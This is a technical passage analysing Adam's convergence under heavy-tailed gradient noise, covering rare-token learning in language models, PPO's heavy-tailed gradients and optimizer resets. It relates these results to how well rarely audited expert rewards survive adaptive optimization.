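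*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) and *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, 2026) allow losses with kinks, where the gradient jumps. Both assume that gradient samples are unbiased, the loss is bounded below, and the true gradient is bounded. At a kink such as the bottom of |x|, no nearby gradient is small, so both papers count a point as nearly stationary if it is the center of a tight cluster of points whose average gradient is small. The guarantee applies to a running average of the parameters at a randomly chosen step.

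Both proofs multiply every learning rate by a fresh random number κ, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For any update z this gives

```
average of [ F(x + κz) − F(x) ]  =  average of [ ∇F(x + κz) · z ]
```

With random learning rates, the change in the loss equals, on average, the gradient at the new point times the update, even if the loss has kinks. The proofs can then treat training as a game in which the optimizer chooses each update before receiving the next gradient, and low regret means a small average gradient. Liu admits that nobody trains with random learning rates and that it is unclear how to prove the result without them.

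For q above 4/3, Pang proves that Adam reaches an average gradient of size e within a number of steps proportional to

```
(1/e)^( 5q/(3q − 4) + 3/2 )
```

At q = 2 this is (1/e)^6.5, while the best possible exponent is 3.5. Pang reaches 3.5 by limiting the length of each update to a radius that the proof specifies in advance. The limit applies to the update after Adam's division, not to the raw gradient. This variant covers every q above 1. The table gives the exponents and the factor by which the number of steps grows when the target error halves.

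| q | Exponent, plain Adam | Factor | Exponent, limited updates | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 91 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1.8 | 7.9 | 240 | 3.75 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 16.5 | 93,000 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 1.4 | 36.5 | 97 billion | 5 | 32 |

The rate proved for plain Adam becomes useless well before q reaches 4/3. Pang leaves open whether plain Adam is this slow or the proof is too weak.

Liu states the result as an error after T steps, which falls like T^(−2(3q − 4)/(19q − 12)) in general and like T^(−2/13) at q = 2. Solving for T gives Pang's exponents. After a million steps, T^(−2/13) is still about 0.12.

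Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, use ordinary decreasing learning rates and the ordinary squared gradient. In exchange, they need a smooth loss. Their condition is that moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most a constant times r^h, for some h between 0 and 1, and that 1 + h is at most q. The rate, apart from logarithms, is

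```
smallest expected squared gradient in K steps  ~  K^( −h/(1 + h) · q/(1 + q) )
```

With the largest h allowed, the rate is K^(−1/3) at q = 2, K^(−1/5) at q = 1.5 and K^(−1/11) at q = 1.2. It is faster than Liu's rate where both sets of assumptions hold.

Ordinary Lipschitz smoothness is the case h = 1, which forces q = 2, so under the theorem, Lipschitz smoothness alone gives no guarantee when the variance is infinite. If the true gradient also stays below a limit G everywhere, the loss meets the condition for every h below 1, including h = q − 1, because a move of distance r changes the gradient by at most the smaller of L·r and 2G, which is never more than (L·r)^h·(2G)^(1 − h). A quadratic doesn't meet the condition for any h below 1, because its gradient grows without limit.

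Convergence to a stationary point depends as much on the schedule for beta1 and beta2 as on smoothness. Oowada and Iiduka send beta1 to zero and let 1 − beta2 shrink faster than 1/k at step k. New gradients then have less and less influence on v, the running average of squared gradients, so v converges. In the limit, Adam becomes SGD with a fixed learning rate for each parameter, and it can't favor small gradients over large ones because its divisor no longer responds to new gradients.

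Liu, Pang, and Oowada and Iiduka each claim to have the first result of its kind. Liu's paper appeared in June 2026. Pang's appeared in July with the same rate, and Pang doesn't mention Liu. Liu was first for Adam as people use it, with a separate divisor for each parameter. Pang analyzes a version with one divisor for the whole gradient, and can claim to be first for that version and for the faster rate with limited updates. Oowada and Iiduka discuss Liu's result, and their claim concerns the ordinary squared gradient, which Liu doesn't bound directly.

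### What the theorems promise for audits

At a fixed audit rate the weighted reward never exceeds r/p, so its variance is finite and no infinite-variance theorem is strictly necessary. But the variance grows without limit as audits become rarer. The average of the noise size raised to the power q is

```
E|noise|^q  =  r^q · [ (1 − p)^q · p^(1 − q)  +  (1 − p) ]
```

which grows like p^(1 − q). For r = 1:

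| Audit rate | Average, q = 1.5 | q-th root, q = 1.5 | q-th root, q = 2 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 32.6 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| 0.001% | 317 | 46.5 | 316 |

The q-th root is the noise level σ in the heavy-tail theorems. Oowada and Iiduka describe the same pattern in finite datasets drawn from a heavy-tailed source. Each dataset has finite variance, but the variance can grow with the dataset's size while lower moments stay bounded.

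Since the noise level grows more slowly at q = 1.5, a heavy-tail theorem might seem the better tool for very rare audits. It isn't, because the theorems charge more for each unit of noise as q falls. When the target error is small, the number of steps in Pang's bound for plain Adam grows like σ^(5q/(3q − 4)). Substituting the noise level gives

```
plain Adam:         steps  ~  p^( −5(q − 1)/(3q − 4) )     p^(−2.5) at q = 2,  p^(−5) at q = 1.5
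limited updates:    steps  ~  p^(−1)                       at every q
```

Plain Adam's bound is best under finite variance. Even then, cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the steps in the bound by about 316 and the expert judgments by about 32. With limited updates, the same cut leaves the number of judgments unchanged, as it does in the bound by Li, Dong and Lin. Adam may therefore not need the extra judgments, which could be an artifact of the proof.

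The settings these theorems require differ more from practice than their rates do. Suppose 1% of steps are audited, the true gradient is at most 1, the audit noise has a standard deviation of 9.95 and the aim is an average gradient of 0.5. Ignoring constants, Pang's theorem for plain Adam sets 1 − beta1 to (0.5/10.95)⁴, which gives a first-moment memory of 230,000 steps, containing 2,300 audits. Beta2 must be at least as large as beta1. With limited updates, the memory is 480 steps and contains about five audits. The usual beta1 of 0.9 gives a memory of ten steps, and most stretches of ten steps contain no audits.

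Training needs such long memories to move in the right direction, not to stay stable. Adam limits the push from a single spike, which already prevents wild jumps at the usual settings, even with infinite variance. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient is steadier still. But if 2% of gradients are +100 and the rest are −1, it moves the wrong way in 98 steps out of 100, and the size of its steps doesn't reveal the error. A stable training run is therefore no evidence that the model is learning from the experts' corrections. To check that, someone would have to measure the expert reward on held-out outputs.

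## Rare words in language models: when adaptive steps help a rare signal

In language modeling, Adam has a reputation for learning rare things that SGD misses. Before Adam, Duchi and colleagues designed AdaGrad to give larger steps to parameters whose features seldom appear. The same division by √v that weakens a rare audited gradient can strengthen a rare signal, depending on the gradients the parameter receives between occurrences of that signal.

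### Why a rarely used parameter gets large steps

Take two parameters whose gradients always have size 1 and point the same way. The first gets a gradient at every step and the second at 1% of steps, with zeros in between. The table shows how far each moves in 10,000 steps, in learning rates:

| Method | Gradient at every step | Gradient at 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10,000 | 100 |
| AdaGrad | 199 | 19 |
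| Adam, beta2 = 0.999 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.95 | 10,000 | over 500 |

The second parameter moves 1% as far as the first under SGD, and about 10% as far under AdaGrad or Adam with the long memory window. Because most of the second parameter's gradients are zero, Adam's running average of their squares, v, stays at about 0.01, so Adam divides each gradient by about 0.1. More generally, a parameter whose gradient arrives with probability p moves p times as far as the first under SGD, and about √p times as far under these adaptive methods.

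The table leaves out the audit weight. Under SGD, multiplying the second parameter's gradients by 100 would let that parameter catch up with the first. Adam and AdaGrad would cancel the weight, and the share would stay at 10%. Adam therefore helps a rare signal that nobody has reweighted, but it cancels most of the effect of a correct reweighting.

### Rare words under SGD and Adam

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so rare tokens together make up much of any text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that this imbalance is a key reason for Adam's advantage. They trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the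 tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. Adam made progress on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 steps, SGD's loss on the rarest tenth was higher than before training.

To test whether imbalance was the cause, they made a data set of handwritten digits imbalanced. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, while Adam learned from both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps. Each step used the whole data set, so sampling noise can't explain the gap between Adam and gradient descent. In similar tests, sign descent,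 which uses only the sign of each gradient, did about as well as Adam.

A simple quadratic shows the mechanism. Give each word k its own parameter w and weight its loss by the word's frequency π:

```
loss               =  Σ π_k · w_k² / 2
gradient descent:  w_k ← (1 − α·π_k) · w_k
sign descent:      w_k ← w_k − α · sign(w_k)
```

In gradient descent, the most common word limits the step size α, because a larger α would make that word's parameter unstable. The parameter for a word 1,000 times rarer then changes about 1,000 times more slowly. Sign descent moves every parameter at the same speed. The output layer of a language model has a similar structure, with a separate row of parameters for each token. Kunstner and colleagues show that once a linear model starts to predict a token correctly, the gradient and the curvature of that token's row both become roughly proportional to the token's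 frequency. Dividing by the size of the gradient then has much the same effect as dividing by the curvature.

They also gave rare classes more weight under SGD. A weight of 1/π, the same form as the audit weight, failed to help on some problems, but 1/√π helped consistently. The milder weight matches the factor by which Adam enlarges the rare parameter's steps in the first table. The comparison with audits is loose because reweighting words changes the objective, while weighting audits restores it.

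Later work supports the mechanism but narrows the claim. Kunstner and Bach's *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies models that predict each word from the one before it. Gradient descent gets worse as the vocabulary grows if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, but it works well at every vocabulary size if the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k². *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) proves an advantage for sign descent in a model where raising one word's probability lowers the others.

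Imbalance in token frequency doesn't produce the gap between Adam and SGD on its own; batch size also matters. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found the same imbalance in its data, but SGD had no rare-token problem with small batches. With large batches, SGD trailed Adam on common and rare tokens alike.

Batch size also determines how often a rare token contributes to the gradient. The GPT-2 runs used about 524,000 tokens per step, so a token that makes up one in 100,000 appears about five times in an average batch. Its row gets a small gradient at nearly every step, and Adam enlarges it. When the audit rate is low, audited samples produce a large gradient at a few steps, so results from large batches are only weak evidence about that case.

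### A rare word's own row is shared

With small batches, a rare word produces large, infrequent gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam then makes the model underestimate the word's probability.

The model computes a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. When a token is the correct answer, the gradient for its score is P − 1, where P is the token's predicted probability. At every other position, the gradient is P. A rare token's score therefore falls slightly at most steps and rises sharply at a few. Under SGD, these changes balance when P equals the token's true frequency Q.

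RMSProp balances them elsewhere. Suppose the token appears once every T steps, with one prediction per step and a memory window of W steps. If T is large and each appearance accounts for nearly all of v, the balance follows in a few lines, with κ = T/W:

```
√v, n steps after an appearance     ≈  S · e^(−n/2W)
push up                             ≈  1/S
pushes down until the next one      ≈  (P/S) · Σ e^(n/2W)
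                                    ≈  (P/S) · 2W · (e^(κ/2) − 1)

setting the two equal, with Q = 1/T:

P/Q  =  κ / [ 2 · (e^(κ/2) − 1) ]
```

The learning rate cancels, so smaller steps don't remove the bias. The quantity κ is one over the number of appearances per memory window, which corresponds to audits per window:

| Appearances per window | Predicted probability / true frequency |
|---|---|
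| 10 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |

The formula assumes that a token's appearances are evenly spaced. If a rare token appears at random times instead, the bias is worse, because some gaps are very long and the downward pushes grow faster than the gap. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, tokens that appeared about 0.2 times per window typically got 3% of their true frequency, while the formula predicts 22%. A 1% audit rate also gives 0.2 audits per window when beta2 = 0.95 and each step uses one output.

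Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities, using 256 predictions per step. The middle column below covers tokens that appear less than once in 20 batches on average. The last column measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Typical probability of rare tokens / their frequency | Distance from the truth |
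|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| AMSGrad, beta2 = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |

SGD has no bias at its resting point, so its 80% is due to unfinished training. The differences among the first three rows are too small to show a bias, but 7% is far outside that range. SGD also fits the true distribution best, which is consistent with its good results at small batch sizes elsewhere.

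Sign descent does even worse. Kar proves that it keeps lowering the score of every token that appears in fewer than half of the batches, however improbable the token already is. The favorable results for sign descent came from training on the whole data set at every step, so every token was always present.

Nobody has yet shown that this bias matters in a large language model. Pretraining batches often contain millions of tokens, so only extremely rare tokens appear less than once per window. Kar expects a larger effect in fine-tuning with small batches and beta2 = 0.95.

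### One rare row at two values of ε

In Kyo's experiment, a rare token's row moved much further than its recorded gradients predicted. The experiment also shows how much such a row depends on the rest of the network. The model had six layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and it trained for 60,000 steps of 2,048 tokens each.

Kyo predicted the movement at a larger ε by keeping m and v from the run at ε = 10⁻⁸ and changing only the divisor. This prediction is exact as long as the gradients stay the same. By the criteria registered before the runs, the main test would pass only if the prediction was off by more than a factor of four with all three random seeds at ε = 10⁻⁴ and with none at 10⁻⁵. The test passed, and two more seeds, registered later, followed the same pattern.

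The test used two training losses. The main one raises the correct token's score and lowers the scores of 15 random tokens. The other is the usual softmax loss, which affects every row at every step. The table gives the row's movement at ε = 10⁻⁴ as a share of its movement at 10⁻⁸:

| Training loss | Predicted from fixed gradients | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random tokens | 1.1–1.9% | 13–16% |
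| Softmax | 1.6–2.8% | 12–14% |

Both losses update a rare token's row even when the token doesn't appear. Drawing 15 random tokens for each of 2,048 positions pushes each row in the vocabulary down about once per step. The token's few appearances push its row the other way, against tens of thousands of these downward steps. Much of the measured movement may come from the downward steps, so the distance a row moves doesn't measure how much the model has learned about the token.

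The other parameters matter too. Raising ε for the row alone produced about 85% of the full reduction in movement, while raising it only for the other parameters produced about 70% with the first loss and 51–56% with softmax. These effects overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

In further runs, Kyo left ε alone and cut the row's learning rate to between 1.1% and 1.9% of normal. The row still moved 13–21% as far as before. A simulated copy of the row, which recalculated its gradient from its own position, reproduced this movement to within about 3%. This supports the explanation that a parameter held back by small steps keeps receiving gradients that would otherwise have shrunk. However, only one of the three seeds supports this explanation under the registered criteria, because the copy slightly overshot in the other two.

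The larger ε may even have helped the model predict rare words. With the softmax loss, the average loss at 500 held-out positions with rare answers fell by about 3.5. Kar's analysis would predict an improvement, because a larger ε limits the downward pushes on a word between its appearances. But almost all the positions came from one stretch of text, and Kyo draws no conclusion from the change.

### How often ε matters

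Adam can enlarge a rare parameter's steps only while √v is well above ε. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou and colleagues counted how often that fails in a language model with 20 million parameters, using equal decay rates from 0.90 to 0.97. The table shows the percentage of values with √v at or below ε, over all steps:

| Part of the model | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings (one row per token) | 40–71% | 11–21% |
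| Output layer (one row per token) | 38–63% | 9–19% |
| Transformer blocks (shared by all tokens) | 0.05–3.5% | 0.001% or less |

When √v is at or below ε, a parameter gets at most half the step it would get if Adam divided by √v alone. These parameters are mostly in the layers with a row for each token, where Adam should help rare words most. Changing ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ changed the average loss by less than 0.01, although ε = 10⁻⁴ raised it by about 0.07 to 0.10. An engineer who chooses ε by average loss could therefore weaken the learning of rare tokens without noticing.

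### Separate and shared parameters

What a parameter receives between rare samples decides whether Adam strengthens the rare signal. Suppose an audited gradient has size 1 before weighting and arrives at 1% of steps, and the routine gradient is pure noise with an average of zero. With beta2 = 0.999, the audits' average push in learning rates per step is approximately:

| Size of routine noise | Adam, audit weight 1 | Adam, audit weight 100 |
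|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

SGD's push would be 0.01 without the audit weight and 1 with it, at any noise level. In the first row, only the audits affect the parameter. Adam's push there is ten times SGD's unweighted push, and the audit weight doesn't change it. In the last row, the routine noise determines the divisor, which shrinks every push, including the audits'. The audit weight then has almost its full effect, but the push is still small. If the routine gradient also opposes the audits, they lose part of their remaining push whenever a window contains few of them.

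Audits of a language model's behavior mostly resemble the case of shared parameters. Experts check a random sample of outputs, so gradients from the audits go to the same transformer blocks that all other outputs train. A bad behavior might depend on parameters that are active only for an unusual kind of prompt, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers may contain such specialized features. But at a 1% audit rate, for every audited response to such prompts, about 99 unaudited ones use the same parameters. If an automatic score rewards the unaudited responses, the parameters still get frequent routine gradients.

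Developers usually have to arrange for some parameters to get gradients only from audits, for example by training a separate output layer on expert scores alone. This also happens if unaudited outputs produce no gradient, which depends on where developers subtract the baseline in the policy gradient. Subtracting the baseline b after weighting the expert's score gives every unaudited output a gradient of −b·∇ log π. Subtracting it before weighting leaves those gradients at zero and is also unbiased. A penalty for drifting from the original model would give unaudited outputs a gradient in either case.

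A training program could measure how much the audited rewards share parameters with everything else by computing the two gradients separately and keeping a running average of the squared audited gradients beside v. If that average accounts for nearly all of a parameter's v, the parameter's gradient comes almost entirely from the audits. If it accounts for almost none, the routine gradient sets the divisor. The program could also keep a separate m for each source and divide both by the same √v + ε. For a given v, Adam's step is proportional to m, so the two sets of steps add up exactly to the parameter's actual movement, apart from any weight decay.

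Kyo's results limit what a developer can conclude from such a record. Without the audits, the model would have followed a different training path and received different routine gradients. Predictions that ignored this kind of effect on later gradients were far off in the test at ε = 10⁻⁴. To find out what the audits changed, a developer would have to train a second model without them and have experts score new outputs from both.

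## Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO and Adam's response to sudden jumps

Reinforcement learning produces rare, very large gradients even without audits. Researchers have studied them closely in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of actions from the current policy and reuses it for several updates. PPO multiplies each action's gradient by a likelihood ratio (the action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy chose it) and ignores the action once this ratio has moved about 20% in the direction the reward pushes it.

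Each gradient also contains the action's advantage, which is the return that followed the action minus a baseline. The actor network learns the policy, and the critic network learns the baseline.

### Where PPO's large gradients come from

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured gradient sizes on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-like bodies. Their main measure was kurtosis:

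```
kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (variance of x)²
```

They report the fourth root of kurtosis, which is about 1.3 for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails. For the weighted reward from random auditing, it is 1.7 at a 10% audit rate, 3.1 at 1% and 5.6 at 0.1%. Kurtosis measures only how extreme the rare values are, so it can't be used to tell an expert's correction from an error.

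At the first update on each new batch, when every likelihood ratio is 1, the gradients of both the actor and the critic became heavier-tailed as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the effect, so the advantages must have caused it. The outliers were mostly negative advantages, and Garg and colleagues suggest that the critic overestimates the value of the corresponding actions.

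Later updates on the same batch use stale data, because the policy has changed since it chose the actions. The actor's gradients then became much more heavy-tailed, especially early in training, and the likelihood ratios accounted for the increase. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution and the update widens that distribution from σ_old to σ_new, the chance of a ratio above t falls like t^(−a), where

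```
a = σ_new² / (σ_new² − σ_old²)
```

Widening the distribution by 10% gives a = 5.8, and widening it by 20% gives a = 3.3. At 41%, a falls to 2 and the variance of the ratio becomes infinite.

These tails seem to hurt training. With PPO's clipping removed, 20 or 30 passes over each batch gave lower rewards and less stable training than the usual ten. In a separate test with ordinary PPO, limiting the size of negative advantages, with the limit tuned for each task, improved results on five of the eight tasks, probably by removing the critic's errors. With audited rewards, however, the outliers are the signal, and limiting them would remove most of it. At a 1% audit rate, limiting a weighted reward of 100 to 10 would remove 90% of the average expert reward.

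Garg and colleagues also replaced PPO's clipping with a robust average. They split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block, and took the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. On seven of the eight tasks, this clearly beat PPO without clipping and nearly matched standard PPO. They conclude that clipping helps mainly by offsetting heavy tails. Adam still made the final update in the robust version, so the comparison doesn't show how much Adam's division contributed.

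The robust average would work poorly for audits. At a 1% audit rate, a block needs at least 69 outputs before it is more likely than not to contain an audit. With smaller blocks, most block averages contain only routine gradients, so the median stays close to the routine gradients.

### Later measurements

Work from 2026 supports the finding about stale data, though it measures likelihood ratios and sample weights instead of gradients. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) describes the ratio's tail by a number k, equal to 1/a in the formula above, so the ratio has finite variance when k is below 1/2. In a simple control problem, Cho and Xu constructed a policy with k = 0.49. Most of its ratios lay outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but estimates based on them were still reliable, so a single ratio outside that range is poor evidence that an estimate is unreliable.

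The method sorts the ratios in each minibatch and sets separate limits for the most extreme ones to produce a target k. The measured k roughly followed targets of 0.33, 0.49 and 0.70 during training. With a target of 0.33, the method was among the strongest on six MuJoCo tasks.

The problem is worse for language models because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) points out that small shifts compound over thousands of tokens. For example, a ratio of 1.001 at each of 2,000 tokens gives a ratio of 7.4 for the response. Stale data are common because training can be two to three times faster when one set of machines generates responses while another trains the model.

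*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a language model trained on responses generated ten updates earlier. The effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision) fell sharply. A few responses then dominated the updates, and reward and accuracy dropped abruptly. This happened even with a limit of 8 on the response-level ratio, which had delayed collapse longest among the clipping methods tested.

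When experts check 1% of outputs, audit weights alone reduce the effective sample size for expert rewards to about 1% of the batch. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights don't grow as the policy changes, so they shouldn't cause the same runaway process by themselves.

### When gradients jump and stay large

Each new batch in PPO changes the objective, and gradients may be larger afterwards for many updates. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, model this as a gradient that has been constant for a long time, suddenly becomes k times larger and stays there. At the n-th update after the jump, ignoring ε, Adam's step in learning rates is

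```
step = [ beta1^n + k·(1 − beta1^n) ] / √[ beta2^n + k²·(1 − beta2^n) ]
```

Adam divides m, its running average of gradients, by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. At the default decay rates, v adjusts far more slowly than m. When gradients suddenly grow, Adam's steps are too long until v adjusts, because v still mostly reflects the old, small gradients.

A single spike has the opposite effect, making later steps too short. In the earlier example of a spike of 200, routine steps were still only a sixth of their normal length 100 updates later. At the same point after a lasting 200-fold jump, they are more than three times their normal length. Both errors occur because v is out of date, still including the large gradient from the spike or too many small gradients from before the jump.

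Ellis and colleagues' remedy, Adam-Rel, keeps m and v but sets Adam's step counter back to zero whenever the objective changes. The counter appears only in the bias correction, which normally compensates for both averages having started at zero. After a very large jump, the old averages are so small by comparison that they might as well be zero, and the correction again gives steps of about one learning rate. The table applies their formulas to a 200-fold jump, and to a reset without a jump:

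| Updates since the jump or reset | Adam, beta2 = 0.999 | Adam, beta2 = 0.95 | Adam-Rel, beta2 = 0.999 | Adam-Rel without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.26 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The oversized steps move the parameter about 1,200 learning rates further than normal steps would when beta2 = 0.999, but only about two learning rates further when beta2 = 0.95.

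Introducing expert audits partway through a run would combine a spike with a jump. If v were 1 when the first audit produced a gradient of 200, the parameter would move by about 31 learning rates. After a few thousand steps with audits on 1% of them, v would average about 400, and each new audit would move the parameter by only about 10 learning rates. The first audit would therefore move the parameter about three times as far as later audits with gradients of the same size.

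### Atari and Craftax results

The first test used DQN, which learns to predict the return from each action. Its targets come from a frozen copy of its network, so the objective changes abruptly whenever the program updates the copy. On ten Atari games, DQN scored 65.7% of human performance with Adam-Rel and 28.8% with Adam. Resetting m, v and the counter together gave 23.5%.

With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games. The two were similar on the games where both scored low, but at the 75th percentile Adam-Rel reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for Adam. On Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which agents trained for a billion steps, Adam-Rel scored higher overall and did better on the two hardest tasks, collecting diamonds and eating a plant. The full reset did far worse than either.

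These results are stronger evidence that the counter reset helps than they are for the proposed reason it helps. In the PPO runs on Craftax, the gradient's size rose by only about 29% with Adam and 45% with Adam-Rel after each new batch, and soon fell below its starting level. A lasting 29% rise would lengthen Adam's steps by at most 27%. The reset itself changes step length much more. PPO often makes 16 updates per batch, and over 16 updates without a jump, Adam-Rel's steps average about 18% of their normal length. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that in that case the reset works like a learning-rate schedule, which may explain much of the gain.

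Gradients can also grow gradually. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that PPO's gradient grows without limit as a policy with normally distributed actions becomes more certain. For such a policy, the typical size of ∇ log π with respect to the mean action is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the actions, so halving σ doubles it. At Adam's default decay rates, gradients that grow by 0.01% per update make its steps about 10% too long, according to the lag formula of Fernández-Hernández and colleagues. This growth may not occur in language models, because they choose among separate tokens and their average gradient tends to shrink as they become certain.

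Equal decay rates remove that lag, and earlier studies had proposed them to keep policies from collapsing in long runs. Ellis and colleagues found no benefit over ordinary Adam on either benchmark. Zhou and colleagues judge in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* that this line of work hasn't shown equal rates to be the best choice in general.

### Resetting everything

The poor results for full resets contradict an earlier finding. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, reset m, v and the counter in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, each time the frozen copy changed. This raised scores on 12 Atari games for every interval between changes that they tried, except an interval of one update. It also raised average scores on the full set of 55 games. In continuous control, where the copy changes gradually, resets helped only a little.

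They argued that old gradients contaminate the averages. The cosine similarity between m and the new gradient averaged 0.389 just before a change of target and −0.002 just after, so the old direction had become useless. But resetting m alone didn't help, while resetting v alone helped a great deal, so outdated gradient sizes seem to have done more harm than outdated directions. This is expected with beta1 = 0.9 and beta2 = 0.999, because v then averages over many more steps than m.

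Ellis and colleagues repeated the test on the same games and again found that full resets did worse than plain Adam. Their scores with resets roughly matched the published ones, so the disagreement probably comes from the plain Adam baseline, whose learning rate they had tuned separately. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) proves an error bound for a version of Adam that restarts both averages and the bias correction at fixed intervals while the objective drifts. Neither result shows which reset works best in practice.

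Frequent full resets would be harmful when audits are rare, even if they helped elsewhere. Suppose a program resets m and v every 16 updates, beta2 is 0.999 and a single audited gradient is far larger than the routine ones. Without resets, the audit pushes the parameter by up to 31.8 learning rates. With resets, the push averages about 2.8, because the next reset erases whatever remains in m and because v has averaged few gradients since the last reset, which gives the audit much more weight in its own divisor. Routine steps then return to full length at the next reset, while the next audit may be several resets away if audits come once per 100 updates. Resetting about 30 updates after each audit would do less damage, since the audit has nearly finished its push by then. Huang and colleagues' SPAM also raises the learning rate gradually over the 150 steps after each reset, which would shrink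 the push from any audit during those steps.

Adam-Rel treats audits more evenly. Its reset multiplies the whole step by a factor that depends only on the counter, so it shrinks updates from audits and routine updates alike.

### Sensitivity to the optimizer

*Where Did My Optimum Go?* (Henderson, Romoff and Pineau, 2018) compared ten optimizers on PPO and A2C, a related policy gradient method. Adam and RMSProp gave the best results overall, but only within a narrow range of learning rates, and they diverged at higher ones. SGD with momentum worked acceptably over a wider range.

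AMSGrad rarely improved on Adam, although its inventors had recommended it for noisy problems. However, *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves that policy gradients with AMSGrad reach a stationary point when rewards are bounded.

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compared Adam with RAdam, a variant that limits Adam's early steps, on 160 generated control problems with known best solutions. PPO used Adam on half of the problems and RAdam on the other half. The variance of the shortfall from the best solution differed by a factor of 2.6 between the two. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect how consistent the results are, even if neither is better on average. An experiment on audits would need many runs per optimizer to separate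 the effect of the audit rate from this variation.

The value of correct weighting also depends on the optimizer. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) tested a correction to the gradient estimate that PPO normally omits. With SGD that rescales every gradient to the same length, a partial correction scored 0.96 on a small problem, compared with 0.34 for standard PPO. Under Adam, the correction's lead shrank to about 20%. In a test on a transformer with Adam, standard PPO succeeded in three of ten runs, a mild correction in five and the full correction in none. Ten runs are too few to rank the first two, but the full correction's failure suggests that the least biased weighting does not always train the best model.

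### An audited output inside PPO

The large gradients in these experiments came from the critic's errors, stale data and changes in the objective. None of the experiments multiplied rewards by an audit weight or varied an audit rate. They show that reinforcement learning already produces large gradients that would compete with those from audits, but they don't show how well Adam would preserve an expert's correction.

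PPO would also use the same audit in more than one Adam update. If it makes four passes over a batch with four updates in each, an audited output contributes to four of the 16 updates. This quadruples the total push under SGD, but under Adam with beta2 = 0.999 the push rises only about 2.3-fold, to roughly 74 times the learning rate, because the repeated spikes also raise v. In the earlier one-parameter example, the number of lost routine steps would grow from 2,617 to about 3,800.

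PPO's clipping may stop the repetition early. If the expert approved of the output, its gradient becomes zero once the output has become 20% more probable, however large the audit weight is. Adam still moves the parameters in the same direction for a few dozen more updates, because m contains the earlier spikes.

Slow expert judgments would make the problem of stale data worse. The policy may go through many updates while an expert spends hours on an output, and the likelihood ratio then multiplies the audit weight. PPO limits this product when the expert approves of an output that has become more common, but not when the expert disapproves of it. If the policy has become five times as likely to produce a bad output since the expert received it, an audit weight of 100 becomes an effective weight of 500. Some of the largest gradients in the run would then come from expert objections to behavior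 that the model had recently learned, and Adam would limit the size of the update from each one, as it does for any other spike.

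## Training language models by reinforcement learning with and without Adam

When a language model learns mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning, a program usually gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In February 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW with plain SGD using such rewards, and the SGD models scored about as well. If that result also held for audited rewards, developers could avoid Adam's bias against rare large gradients by switching to SGD.

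### Four optimizers on the same tasks

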